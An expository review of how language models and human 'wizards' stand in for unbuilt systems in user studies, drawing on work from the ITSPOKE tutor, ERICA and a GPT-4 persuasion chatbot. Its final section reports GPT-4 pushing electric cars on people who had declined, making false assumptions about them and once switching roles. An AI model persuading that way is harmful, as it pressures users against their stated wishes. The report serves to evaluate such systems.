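# When evaluations of language models standing in for unbuilt systems mislead

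## Language models as stand-ins for systems that do not exist yet

Large language models let designers test software on people before it is built. The designer gives a model a prose description of the planned system, and people use the model as if it were the finished product. Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, did something close to this with a talking assistant for cars. Forty people drove in a motion-based simulator under three conditions: with no assistant, with an assistant limited to scripted lines, and with OpenAI's ChatGPT application, which could hold an open-ended conversation but also played a scripted line after certain road events. With ChatGPT, drivers accelerated more evenly and held their lane more steadily. They also rated it above the scripted assistant for competence and for affective trust, which rests more on feeling than on a record of reliability.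 Bond and colleagues concluded that such assistants could make driving safer and more enjoyable.

A car maker that acted on this conclusion would be selling a different assistant from the one those forty people talked to. It would choose its own model, write its own instructions and connect the result to the car's microphones and navigation. It might later change supplier. Volkswagen announced in 2024 that it would put ChatGPT into some of its cars, and has since presented an assistant based on Google's Gemini. The simulator results are evidence about the car maker's assistant only so far as it resembles the one in the simulator in the ways that affected the drivers.

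### Models, prompts and specifications

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text until it can plausibly continue almost any text, including one side of a conversation. The text it receives is the prompt. A prompt can be a single question or a page of instructions, for example telling the model to speak as the voice of a car, keep answers short, and never guess at road conditions. Instructions that describe the behaviour and limits of a system somebody intends to build are that system's specification. The intended system is the target system, and the prompted model is its stand-in.

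Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro (2025) describe this work in detail in *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz*. They wanted an assistant, SocraBot, that would follow a mechanical designer's screen and speech in a 3D design program and offer unprompted reflective questions, help with sketching and planning, and software tips. They wrote instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. Their first version put everything into one long prompt, which the model could not follow, so they split it into smaller prompts, one for each type of support. In sessions with live users, the model often misinterpreted what the person was doing, so they separated the step that interprets the user's activity from the step that writes the message.

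The recurring problem is a gap in fidelity, which is how closely a stand-in's behaviour matches what its specification, or an existing reference system, would produce. Fidelity can change within a session because models can depart further from their initial instructions as a conversation lengthens, which is called instruction drift.

Designers mostly care about the target system, and tend to want to know whether it will be safe, whether people will understand it, and how much people will rely on it. The second of these is usually called legibility, which means how well a user can tell what a system is doing and why, and predict what it will do next. More reliance is not always better. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system only where it is reliable, so the higher trust ratings in the driving study would be a bad sign if the eventual assistant gave wrong directions half the time.

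Testing on prompted models spread quickly because it needs little expertise. *PromptInfuser* (2023) describes designers with no training in machine learning who could already turn a model into a summariser, translator or chatbot by writing prompts. In *Prototyping with Prompts* (2024), product teams building a tool for marketing copy spent their sessions on questions such as how to get a model "to think like a marketing expert". By 2026, prototyping in ordinary code had become easier too. According to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), coding agents can produce several divergent prototypes with so little effort that clients can try them out before anyone has worked out the requirements.

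### The person behind the curtain

People were simulating unbuilt systems long before language models existed. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, trace the practice to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk by having a person simulate the machine. In 1983 Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz did the same for a "listening typewriter", which would display an author's words as they were dictated. Speech recognition was not nearly good enough, so a hidden typist transcribed the speech. Murray, Arnott and colleagues, in *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor*, report the conclusion that people could probably compose letters with such a machine. A later partial replication, *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, replaced the typist's ordinary keyboard with a machine shorthand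 system. The change matters because the person dictating experiences the typist's speed as the machine's, even though it doesn't indicate how fast a speech recogniser will be.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden operator, called the wizard, produces the behaviour of a supposedly automatic system. The wizard can be a person or, now, a language model. J. F. Kelley named the method while a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the term around 1980, after the wizard in L. Frank Baum's novel who works his effects from behind a curtain.

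*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* describes how Kelley developed CAL, a calendar program that accepts plain typed English. He began by interviewing 23 professionals about how they kept their appointments. He then wrote the database functions and, with no language software in place, interpreted what people typed himself. He built a first language processor from their sentences. Fifteen more participants used this half-working program while Kelley intercepted its mistakes. After each session he added the words and phrases it had missed, and he had to intervene less and less. Finally, six new people used CAL without Kelley intervening. They stored 87 appointments, of which the program got three wrong without anyone noticing, a success rate of 97 per cent. Counting the errors that the user or the program caught as well, the rate was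 86 per cent.

Nobody in the earlier sessions seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone, even when the "computer" made spelling mistakes. This belief is useful because people adjust their language to whoever they think is listening. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, give this as the reason for keeping up the illusion, although they doubt that the illusion would hold today, given how long a human wizard takes to answer. They also explain why developers need a wizard. A system that learns from data should learn from conversations with its real users, but those conversations cannot take place until the system exists, so the wizard stands in for it while developers collect data.

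Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers and voice-interface designers about the Wizard of Oz method. Thirteen had used it to explore ideas before implementing them, and eight had used it to collect data. When asked what went wrong, nine mentioned delays caused by the wizard and seven mentioned the difficulty of keeping the wizard hidden.

The method is still in use. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) had a medically trained researcher operate a voice assistant for 73 skin cancer patients who were practising how to dress a wound. They then replayed the patients' questions to seven language models. Even the best model, with the full procedure and a clinical handout in its prompt, gave faulty answers to 39 per cent of the questions. A patient who had learned to rely on the researcher's answers could not have relied on the models' answers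 in the same way. Gmeiner and colleagues point out more generally that human wizards rarely reproduce the characteristic limitations of real AI systems, which is one reason researchers have begun to combine wizards with models. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), the wizard sometimes had GPT-4o draft a message to the participant and edited the draft before sending it. In the SocraBot sessions, the model wrote the messages and a designer approved them.

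### Scarecrows

The next step is to replace the person with a language model. Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Scarecrows in Oz* for research on how people interact with robots. A robot in this research needs many abilities at once, such as hearing, parsing sentences, keeping track of a dialogue and deciding where to look, but a laboratory is usually interested in only one or two of them. They suggested using language models for the rest. A "Scarecrow", named after Baum's character without a brain, is a "brainless" black-box module that a researcher temporarily puts into a robot's software so that the whole chain from input to action runs.

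The main example is DIARC, a software architecture that many robot studies have used. Most research on it concerns high-level problems, such as working out what a speaker intends or which object a phrase refers to. The system must first turn incoming text into logical formulas, using hand-written rules in a difficult grammatical formalism. An undergraduate who wants to study moral reasoning in robots therefore has to learn the formalism first. With a Scarecrow, the student writes a short prompt asking ChatGPT for the translation and gets on with the project.

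The case for using language models as stand-ins rests largely on comparing them with methods researchers already accept. Language models are opaque and inconsistent, and studies that depend on them are hard to replicate, but the same is true of human wizards, the people who simulate a system's behavior in a study. Researchers also commonly use crude placeholders, such as a robot that stares at any face it detects, and a language model may well do better than that. A laboratory can also run several Scarecrows, as these stand-in models are called, in one robot at the same time, while using several wizards at several consoles would be impractical.

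Williams and colleagues also describe the dangers of using language models this way. Models state falsehoods confidently and can reproduce racist and sexist stereotypes, and these faults matter more in a robot because people find robots persuasive. A model's behavior can also vary between runs and between versions. The risks depend on which component the model stands in for. A Scarecrow that composes the robot's speech can insult people much more easily than one that turns commands into logic. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to report where and why they used a model, along with the prompts and the exact version.

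They argue that the ease of plugging in a model hides how far the result may be from something anyone could deploy. This warning applies however good the model is. If anything, a better model makes the problem worse, because a demonstration that runs smoothly gives people no reason to ask which parts of the system have been built.

They also distinguish Scarecrows from language models chosen on their merits. If a parser based on a language model were the best in the research literature and met all of a project's needs, it would be an ordinary engineering choice, even if its prompt and code were identical to a Scarecrow's. The difference is whether the researcher plans to replace the model. A researcher who uses a Scarecrow should explain what would have to replace it and how hard that would be, while one who plans to keep the model should explain how others should validate it.

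Serge Thill, a cognitive scientist, sees this as a return to what Kelley intended. In *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, Thill (2026) complains that robot researchers use wizards to act out any scenario they like and never build the abilities that the wizard supplies. The original method required code to replace the wizard completely, and each piece had to take over without making the whole system perform worse. Thill considers Scarecrows an exception because they are meant to be replaced, but he asks how a field could rediscover a procedure from the 1980s apparently without realising it. Kelley also had his last six participants use the real program, so he did not have to infer its performance from his own as the wizard. A Scarecrow study can easily lack this step.

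*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of language models in human-computer interaction research, raises the question of whether using a hidden human to simulate a system still offers any benefit when a working prototype takes so little to build. The argument for using a prototype instead is good when the product will itself be a prompted model, because the stand-in may be an early draft of the product. It is weaker for a robot whose makers intend to replace the model with a conventional parser or planner.

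### Two sources of error

None of these papers writes the error of a stand-in as a sum, but simple bookkeeping splits it into two parts. Let R be whatever the test measures, for example an average trust rating, with the same kind of users doing the same tasks throughout. Then:

R(stand-in) − R(built) = [R(stand-in) − R(specification followed perfectly)] + [R(specification followed perfectly) − R(built)]

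The middle quantity is subtracted once and added once, so the equation holds for any numbers. The first bracket is the error due to lack of fidelity, meaning that the model did not behave as instructed. The second is the effect of the build difference, meaning all the ways the finished system departs from its specification.

In an invented example, the specification for an in-car assistant requires it to admit when it has no information about the road ahead. The language model prompted to stand in for the assistant sometimes fails to do this and sounds surer than it should. Test drivers give it a trust score of 4.4 out of 5, but they would have given 4.0 to an assistant that followed the specification exactly. The company then builds the product with a cheaper speech recogniser that mishears people, and drivers give it 3.5. The test therefore overestimated the product's score by 0.9 points,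 of which 0.4 came from the model's poor fidelity to the specification and 0.5 from the change of speech recogniser.

The split is useful because the two parts need different remedies. The designer can address the first part by reading the transcripts, finding where the model bluffed, and rewriting the prompt. A better prompt won't change the other 0.5, which came from a purchasing decision that nobody had made at the time of the test.

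The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the stand-in admits its ignorance as it should but answers more slowly than the specification allows, and scores 3.5. The built assistant answers promptly but mishears people, and also scores 3.5. The prediction is exactly right, even though the error is −0.5 in the first bracket and +0.5 in the second. If the designer then fixes the delay, the stand-in follows the specification more closely, but its score rises to 4.0 and the prediction gets worse. A single successful prediction is therefore weak evidence that a stand-in is good.

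The middle term can rarely be observed, because a system that followed the specification perfectly would be the target system, which nobody has. It is often not a single number either, because a prose specification leaves cases open, and two assistants could both comply with it and earn different scores. Something close to it is sometimes available for individual answers. Bali and colleagues had two researchers, one a medical professional, write a reference response to each patient question using only what the assistant could have known, and judged the models against these responses. This comparison shows where an answer departs from the ideal, but not how patients would have felt about an assistant that always gave the ideal answer.

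A fault has decision impact when it changes which design should be chosen, not just the predicted numbers. The size of the error alone doesn't determine this. If the designer is choosing between two versions of the assistant and the stand-in overstates both scores by 0.9 points, the better version still scores higher.

### Standing in for the system and standing in for its users

In everything described so far, the model takes the place of the machine and the people are real. Researchers also do the reverse, simulating the person instead. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) examines whether a language model can serve as the wizard. It contrasts the usual arrangement with an "Oz of Wizard" method from robotics, in which experimenters simulate the human to evaluate the robot. A simulated user is a language model prompted to act as a person using the system under test. The prompt in *Quantifying the Utility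 of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tells the model to stay in character as a user, and one of its personas is a typical user who makes occasional mistakes and minimises effort.

Simulated users add an error that the two brackets leave out, because R in the identity is a reaction from real people. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) covers ten user studies re-run with simulated participants talking to a simulated assistant. For one study, on the personality people would like a home assistant to have, the researchers gave the simulated participants the average personality scores of the original ones, showed them the same storyboards, and compared the two groups' ratings. They could make this comparison because someone had already run the study with people, and a system that nobody has built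 usually has no such record.

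## Human operators compared with the automated systems they imitated

Some research groups have run a Wizard-of-Oz study, then built the system, and kept recordings from both. Comparing the recordings shows whether people treat a human-operated system the way they treat the automated one. The longest series of these comparisons is of ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor from the University of Pittsburgh that asks students questions about basic mechanics and starts a remedial dialogue after a wrong answer.

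### A tutor with a hidden grader

*Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System* (Thomason and Litman, 2013) compared 21 students who used a tutoring system with a hidden human operator (a "wizard") and 25 who used a fully automated version. Earlier studies had varied whether users believed a human was operating the system, and found that people talk at greater length when they believe this. Thomason and Litman tried to hold this belief constant by not telling the first group about the wizard.

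The wizard also only marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the tutor's lines and synthetic voice were the same in both versions. In the automated version, a speech recogniser and a language-understanding model did the marking. The recogniser got 19 per cent of words wrong, and the final verdict was right 87 per cent of the time. Most of the wrong verdicts (72 per cent) were rejections of correct answers, which made up roughly one in eleven of all verdicts.

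Thomason and Litman compared the groups one question at a time, because wrong verdicts give students extra remedial questions. They had 3,576 answers to 111 questions. For each answer, they computed ten voice features, such as pitch, loudness and duration, and 69 wording features, such as the percentage of pronouns. At least one feature differed significantly between the groups on 61 questions, which account for 67 per cent of the answers.

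The 67 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers ran up to 79 tests per question at the 5 per cent level, so about four features per question could have differed by chance (fewer in practice, since many word categories never appear in a two-word answer). They then shuffled the students into two random groups and discarded any feature that also differed between those groups. But a chance difference in the real comparison will seldom recur in a shuffled one, so this check leaves most chance differences in place. Using ten shuffles reduced the figure to 58 per cent.

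The direction of the differences is more persuasive. The wizard's students used more pronouns on all ten questions where pronoun use differed, and the automated tutor's students took longer on 18 of the 19 questions where the duration of the answer differed. These results are not independent, because the same students answered all the questions, but chance alone would have split them more evenly. Thomason and Litman also trained a small decision tree for each question to guess which version a student had used. The trees did significantly better than always naming the larger group on 21 of 97 questions, and chance would account for about five.

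In the transcripts, when the tutor asked how the directions of two forces compare, nine students with the wizard answered "they are opposite" and three answered "opposite". With the automated tutor, two gave the full sentence and eight the single word. Students of the automated tutor also over-articulated, as people do with a listener who keeps mishearing, and one took almost four seconds to say "yes". Thomason and Litman suggested that these students had lost confidence in the tutor's accuracy, and expected the gap between the groups to widen over a session as errors accumulated, but left that question for later work.

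They give no standardised effect sizes, so the study shows a difference but not how large it is. The two groups also came from separate experiments, so the students themselves may have differed. Drummond and Litman (2011), in *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*, had better-matched groups, because the 2008 experiment they analysed randomly assigned students to a wizarded or an automated tutor. They trained a model to detect when a student sounds uncertain and tested it on a separate 53 students of the automated tutor. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 56.7 when it was trained on 19 of the wizard's students and 58.8 when it was trained on 19 of the automated tutor's. Drummond and Litman ran no significance test, and a difference of two points on a single test set could easily be noise. When they added each training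 set to a larger body of older wizard data, the model trained with the automated tutor's data again scored higher, at 65.8 against 63.5.

### Did the tutor's benefit survive automation?

A designer would care more about whether the tutor chosen through the wizard study works. In a 2007 experiment, the wizard also judged in real time whether each student sounded uncertain, and the tutor gave extra help after correct but uncertain answers. Drummond and Litman report that students who got a simple form of this help learned more than students in the other conditions.

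Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011), in *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation*, tested a tutor that detected student uncertainty automatically. It again did better than two versions without the adaptation, but the difference was significant only for a subset of students. From their error analysis, they attributed much of this to noisy detection, which meant that students got the extra help less often than intended. Where the tutor recognised uncertainty correctly, the help worked. In terms of the two-part error sum, this is mostly a build difference, because the finished tutor often missed uncertainty that the wizard could detect.

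Later results are harder to interpret. In *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014) tested an automated tutor that responded to disengagement, with or without the response to uncertainty. Men who used the disengagement version achieved 62 per cent of their possible improvement, against 39 per cent for men who used the plain tutor. Women did not benefit, although only women had benefited in an earlier wizard study of the uncertainty response. These results don't show that automation caused the reversal, because the tutors responded to different things and the groups had between 7 and 16 students each.

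An intermediate analysis examined which signals predict learning. With human labels, disengagement predicted learning and uncertainty added nothing. With automatic labels, the two signals together predicted learning significantly better than disengagement alone, perhaps because one noisy signal made up for the faults of the other. A designer would therefore have kept the uncertainty detector based on the automatic labels but dropped it if only the human operator's labels were available. In the 2014 experiment, adding the uncertainty response made no difference to learning, which is closer to what the human labels had suggested.

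### ERICA as listener and interviewer

*Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) compares an autonomous system with human operators who had much more freedom than the tutor's wizard, who never spoke to anyone. It uses recordings of ERICA, a humanlike android that speaks Japanese. In one task, ERICA listens attentively while the user talks for five to eight minutes about something like food or travel. A hidden operator ran 109 of these sessions, and the autonomous system ran 100. In the other task, ERICA conducts a practice job interview of about nine minutes. An operator ran 29 of these sessions, and the autonomous system ran 44. The users believed throughout that the robot was autonomous.

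Elmers and colleagues split the users' speech at every pause of 200 milliseconds or more and measured each stretch. Each standardised difference below is the operator's mean minus the autonomous mean, divided by the pooled standard deviation, calculated from their published means, standard deviations and counts. Backchannels are short acknowledgements such as "mhmm", or "hai" in Japanese.

| User's speech | Listening: operator / autonomous | Standardised difference | Interview: operator / autonomous | Standardised difference |
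|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per stretch | 10.63 / 9.91 | 0.08 | 11.46 / 14.00 | −0.21 |
| Characters per second | 6.56 / 6.04 | 0.22 | 7.77 / 7.29 | 0.18 |
| Backchannels per second | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Laughs per second | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.09 |

All of these are small by the usual conventions, under which 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The difference in the length of stretches also changes direction, with users speaking in longer stretches to the operator when ERICA was listening and in shorter ones when it was interviewing. The difference in fillers such as "um" reverses too. In listening, they appeared in 30 per cent of stretches with the operator and 27 per cent without, and in interviews in 30 per cent with and 46 per cent without.

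A measurement of a human operator's bias in one setting cannot be relied on to correct results in another. Based on the listening sessions, a designer would multiply the operator's figure by 0.93 to predict the autonomous system's. In the interviews, that correction lowers the operator's figure from 11.46 to 10.7, which is further from the autonomous system's true figure of 14.00.

The reversal concerns how users broke up their speech, not how much they said. Multiplying the average length by the number of stretches gives about 2,300 characters per listening session with the operator and 1,700 without. For interviews, the totals are about 1,700 and 1,400. If sessions lasted equally long in both conditions, users said more to the operator in both tasks, which fits the longer answers that students gave the tutor's wizard. In the interviews, they spoke to the operator in more but shorter stretches,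 some of which were probably just backchannels.

It is hard to say what caused any of these differences. The operators spoke through ERICA's speaker in their own voices, whereas the autonomous system used a synthetic voice, so the voice changed along with the wording, timing and understanding. Elmers and colleagues think that stress explains why the two tasks had different results, and that the operator made the interview feel more real. They may be right, but the recordings were made over several years, on topics ranging from travel to hardship during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

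The very low p-values (below 0.001 for nearly every measure) are also misleading. The tests treated more than 40,000 stretches of speech from 209 listening sessions as independent observations, but a talkative person produces long stretches all session. If each session has m stretches, and stretches from the same session correlate at ρ, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Listening sessions with an operator averaged 217 stretches, so even a modest ρ of 0.1 would cut the sample by a factor of about 23. At that value, the difference in length falls from nearly eight standard errors to under two in listening, and from nearly ten to under three in interviews. Nobody has published the real ρ, though it would be easy to estimate from the public data. Until someone does, the interview difference looks fairly solid and the listening difference could be noise. Even if the listening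 difference is noise, a correction factor from one task would not transfer to the other, because the operator would shorten stretches in only one of them.

Elmers and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell from a single stretch of conversation whether the user was talking to an operator. The best reached 71 per cent accuracy in listening and 69 per cent in interviews, compared with 64 and 51 per cent for always guessing "operator". The classifiers relied mostly on loudness, pitch and, in listening, speaking rate. Some of their accuracy may come from changes in the recording set-up over the years.

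### Mistakes that people find hard to make

Since the tutor's errors seem to have changed how students spoke, a wizard ought to make errors too. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, built a tool for this and tried it with ten industrial design students, all of whom had used machine learning in a project. The students played the image recogniser in a smart kitchen countertop. They watched a video of someone adding 12 ingredients to bowls and sent a prediction for each, with a confidence score. The prediction could be the correct label or one of four kinds of error:

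- a segmentation error, which picks out the wrong part of the scene
- a similarity error, such as sugar for salt
- a wild error, such as a carrot for sugar
- no recognition at all

The students did this twice, aiming for 50 and then 70 per cent accuracy, and averaged 59 and 69 per cent. The first average was about one ingredient over the target, even though the screen showed a running score throughout. Jansen and Colombo noticed that the students were reluctant to make errors at the start.

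The students simulated the number of errors more realistically than the kinds. They mostly chose similarity errors and hardly ever wild ones, because they looked for a mistake that made sense to them. One said that failing to recognise an ingredient "would be weird to make because I know what it is". They also projected their own ignorance onto the machine. They got coconut oil wrong 85 per cent of the time, against an average of 32 per cent for the other ingredients, and one explained that they had never used it. Students thought eggs and carrots were easy to recognise because of their distinctive shapes, although a real recogniser would also have to identify grated carrot.

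The students expected similarity errors to harm trust less than other kinds of error. One said that a system that mistook a carrot for a strawberry would seem stupid. A wizard who avoids such mistakes is therefore likely to make the product look more trustworthy than it will be. But no users took part in this study, so the effect on trust is the students' guess.

Students also gave higher confidence scores to correct predictions, and Jansen and Colombo count this as another departure from real models, which can be just as confident when they are wrong. This is weak evidence of a difference, because any classifier with useful confidence scores gives higher ones to correct answers on average, and correctness explained only 13 per cent of the variation in the students' scores. How often the students were confidently wrong would be a better measure, since those errors are the most likely to mislead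 a user.

Jansen and Colombo suggest that the designer could fix the number of each kind of error in advance and let the software distribute them at random, so that the wizard only has to identify the ingredient. That would remove the problem of the wizard's reluctance to make wild errors, but it would not reproduce how real recognisers fail, because they often fail repeatedly on the same kind of input. A user can learn to work around a countertop that never recognises coconut oil, but not one that fails at random.

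Few researchers seem to check for wizard error. Riek reviewed 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments with robots, published from 2001 to 2011, and found that only two (3.7 per cent) reported measuring it. Jansen and Colombo cite the same figure as the share of studies that included deliberate errors, but researchers can measure a wizard's errors without planning any. Riek's reporting guidelines cover both deliberate and accidental errors, though researchers who follow them may still have only accidental ones to report. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) reports, in its entry for wizard error, that the experimenters repeated the one session in which the robot malfunctioned. This was a sensible way to keep the sessions comparable, but it also removed the only failure from which the researchers could have learned something about how users react.

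### What the wizard can hear

In Riek's review, about 91 per cent of the experiments limited what the wizard could make the robot do or say, but only 11 per cent limited how the wizard recognised what the user was doing. Restricting the output makes sense when the aim is to automate it later. *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (2018), for example, compares data from wizards who type freely and wizards who press buttons to see which better trains an automatic system. But students still behaved differently even though the tutor's wizard had almost no freedom of output.

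In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira (2026) varied whether the wizard could hear the user. Five novice wizards, all with some experience of performing, controlled a Furhat robot, a talking head with a projected face. Each of 25 users had three five-minute conversations with the robot about ethical dilemmas, and the wizard used a different interface for each. With the restricted interface, the wizard saw video and an automatic transcript of the user's speech, and chose from scripted lines that the robot spoke in a synthetic voice. The unrestricted interface differed only in letting the wizard hear the user. The third interface was a virtual-reality headset. The wizard saw through a camera on the robot's head and spoke freely in their own voice, while the robot copied their facial expressions.

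| | Transcript only | Transcript and live audio | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before the robot replied | 6.70 s | 2.69 s | 2.27 s |
| User's total speech | 93 s | 106 s | 123 s |
| Perceived intelligence (out of 5) | 3.16 | 3.61 | 3.95 |
| Likeability (out of 5) | 2.88 | 3.55 | 4.04 |

The first two columns are the useful ones for a designer, because the robot had the same voice system, script and gestures in both. Users still found it more intelligent and more likeable when the wizard could hear them. Much of this difference may be due to the delay, which was four seconds shorter but still far longer than the roughly 200 milliseconds typical between people. The virtual-reality column is harder to interpret because the voice, wording, camera and facial expressions all changed at once.

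The human voice also made the disguise less convincing. When users were asked at the end whether a person might have been controlling any of the systems, 42 per cent named the virtual-reality version, and about half of those mentioned the voice. The question was leading, but the result casts some doubt on the ERICA comparison, in which the robot spoke with the operators' own voices. Some of ERICA's users may have guessed that a person was controlling it, in which case their beliefs also differed between conditions. Some studies use no disguise and let users see the operator.

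The interfaces that suited the users did not always suit the wizards. The wizards found virtual reality the most demanding and rated the interface with live audio and scripted lines the easiest to use. With transcripts alone, they struggled with recognition errors and timing, and two said they felt rude for interrupting. The robot interrupted the user in about 18 per cent of changes of speaker with transcripts alone and 6 per cent with virtual reality.

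Torubarova and colleagues recommend telepresence of this kind for more studies, arguing that it better reflects future robots. That is reasonable for exploring what people might want from a very capable robot. But the clumsy interface probably works better for predicting how people will react to a particular robot whose software works from an imperfect transcript, because it gives the wizard some of the same handicaps as the robot.

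### When the wizard is a language model

The tutor result should also apply to language models, because it does not seem to depend on the grader being a person. The wizard supplied one judgement per answer, and the students apparently reacted to how rarely those judgements were wrong. A language model that graded as well would presumably have had the same effect. So a company that tests with a strong model and ships a weaker one should expect its test users to speak more freely than its customers will. This particular gap disappears if the company ships the same model with the same speech recogniser.

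ERICA's figures apply much less well to language models. Laughter and backchannels may have been responses to a human voice and human timing, and a language model speaking through the robot's synthetic voice would have neither. Each task would still need to be checked separately, since a model may also suit one kind of conversation better than another.

The pattern of errors in the kitchen study partly reflects the ten students who acted as operators. A language model has no experience of failing to buy coconut oil and no reason to feel awkward about calling sugar a carrot. But like the students, a model that knows the right answer has to invent a wrong one to imitate an error. Whether models can make realistic mistakes when instructed to needs a separate test.

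Human wizards can be overloaded and slow to find the right button. A model avoids these problems but has delays of its own. Human wizards also differ from one another. *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, by Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, analysed three studies and found that wizards' behaviour can vary enough to affect what participants experience. Using one model throughout removes the differences between people but leaves the variation between runs.

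The interface study suggests that designers can reduce the excess of understanding by controlling the language model's input. The model receives only what they send it, so they can give it the transcript from the recogniser they plan to use, errors included, instead of clean text. They can also add errors to the output. Thomason and Litman proposed deliberate wizard errors to make users respond as they would to a less accurate system, and a few lines of code could introduce them for a human or a model. To imitate the physics tutor, the code would overturn enough verdicts that about 9 per cent of all answers were correct but rejected, and nearly 4 per cent were wrong but accepted. Those rates come from the finished tutor, so designers who have not built theirs yet would have to guess, or run the test at several error rates and see how much the users' behaviour changes.

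## GPT-4 as the hidden operator of a persuasion chatbot

In *On LLM Wizards* (2024), Jingchao Fang and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute used GPT-4 as the wizard, or hidden operator, of a chatbot meant to persuade people to adopt greener habits, such as driving an electric car. Building a specialised chatbot would take training data, computing power and labour, and they wanted to see how people would react to it first. They used GPT-4 as it stood in autumn 2023. OpenAI and its competitors have since released much better models, which may not share all of its faults, but a design team could still follow the same procedure today.

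GPT-4 first plays both the wizard and the participant, so that no real participant is exposed if the wizard behaves badly. The researchers then fix the problems they find and let the wizard talk to people.

### GPT-4 talking to itself

The wizard was called Jamie and the simulated participant Leslie. Each had an assigned age, income, education, political party, gender and ethnicity. Their prompts told them to stay in character, never swap roles, keep messages under 80 words and avoid repetition. Jamie could chat about anything in some conversations, had a set topic in others, and in the rest had to persuade Leslie to do something, such as buy an electric car or give to Save the Children. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They generated 131 conversations of 25 messages each and used software to score them.

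The toxicity score came from Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a message is toxic. Jamie's messages averaged 0.02, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. The low average is good evidence that Jamie wasn't abusive, at least to someone as polite as Leslie, whose messages also averaged 0.02. But the score doesn't measure whether Jamie's claims were true. In one sample message, which scored 0.004, Jamie assures Leslie that electric cars "can easily cover 200–300 miles on a single charge", and a made-up range would presumably have scored just as low.

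The researchers measured sentiment with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to 1, largely by looking up positive and negative words. Jamie's messages averaged 0.73. The researchers were looking for bias, which might show up as a more negative tone towards some groups, and found no such difference. But a program that looks up words can score a message as the opposite of what it means. Jamie's reassurance that electric cars are no likelier than others to catch fire scored −0.55, probably because it mentions fire, collisions and accidents. A message telling Jamie that working-class people can't afford electric cars scored 0.27.

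The other measures changed as the conversations went on:

| Jamie's messages | Up to turn 4 | Turns 5 to 8 | Turn 9 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to Jamie's previous message | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Similarity in wording to Jamie's previous message | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Readability | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A small language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and the similarity in meaning between two messages is scored as the cosine of the angle between their lists. Identical messages score 1. A high score can mean that Jamie was repeating things, or just that Jamie stayed on the subject. Scores averaged 0.52 when Jamie could chat freely and 0.68 when Jamie had something to sell, a difference one would expect with any salesperson.

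Fang and colleagues therefore added the second measure, based on the longest sequence that two messages have in common. They took its rise to mean that Jamie was reusing more and more text word for word. That is probably too strong, because the matching parts of the sequence don't have to be adjacent. Two of their sample messages have hardly a phrase in common and still score 0.40, which suggests that the software was matching letters, not words. Still, both measures rose together, and the one full transcript they print does contain word-for-word repetition. After several sensible exchanges about solar panels, Leslie introduces herself a second time and then sends Jamie's message back unchanged, including the greeting "Hi Leslie!"

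Readability is the Flesch score, which depends only on sentence length and the number of syllables per word. The researchers wanted it to catch senseless text, but nonsense made of short words gets an excellent score. The last fall in the table, from 0.47 to 0.40, was also not quite statistically significant. The score did help in judging the temperature setting. Readability dropped from 0.53 at a temperature of 1 to 0.15 at 1.5, the highest they tried. That same setting produced the least repetition, with a similarity of 0.48 against 0.59, so a designer who looked only at repetition would have picked the setting with the least readable messages.

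### Jamie meets people

The researchers gave the wizard the settings that had worked best, including a temperature of 1. They recruited 56 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All lived in the United States, had a driving licence and didn't own or lease an electric car. Each exchanged messages with Jamie for 12 turns while Jamie tried to persuade them to get an electric car.

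They liked Jamie, rating rapport at 4.40, their impression of their chat partner at 4.46 and the quality of the conversation at 4.42 on five-point scales. Jamie also stopped becoming more repetitive. The similarity between its successive messages averaged 0.48 in 25 of these conversations and 0.57 in 25 similar ones with the other model, Leslie, a large difference of more than one standard deviation. This is probably because people kept bringing up new things, whereas Leslie tended to echo Jamie. At least some of Jamie's drift away from the instruction not to repeat itself therefore came from the choice of partner.

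Two experts in human-computer interaction then read all 50 conversations and found faults that the software had missed. Jamie was too much of a salesman, staying polite but continuing to push when people clearly didn't want to buy an electric car, and never suggesting a compromise such as leasing one. Jamie also made false assumptions about people, for example that they could charge a car at home overnight or that money was no problem, and showed little empathy when they said the cars were too expensive. In one of the conversations between the two models, Jamie switched roles and began explaining why a car was unaffordable, as if it were a participant.

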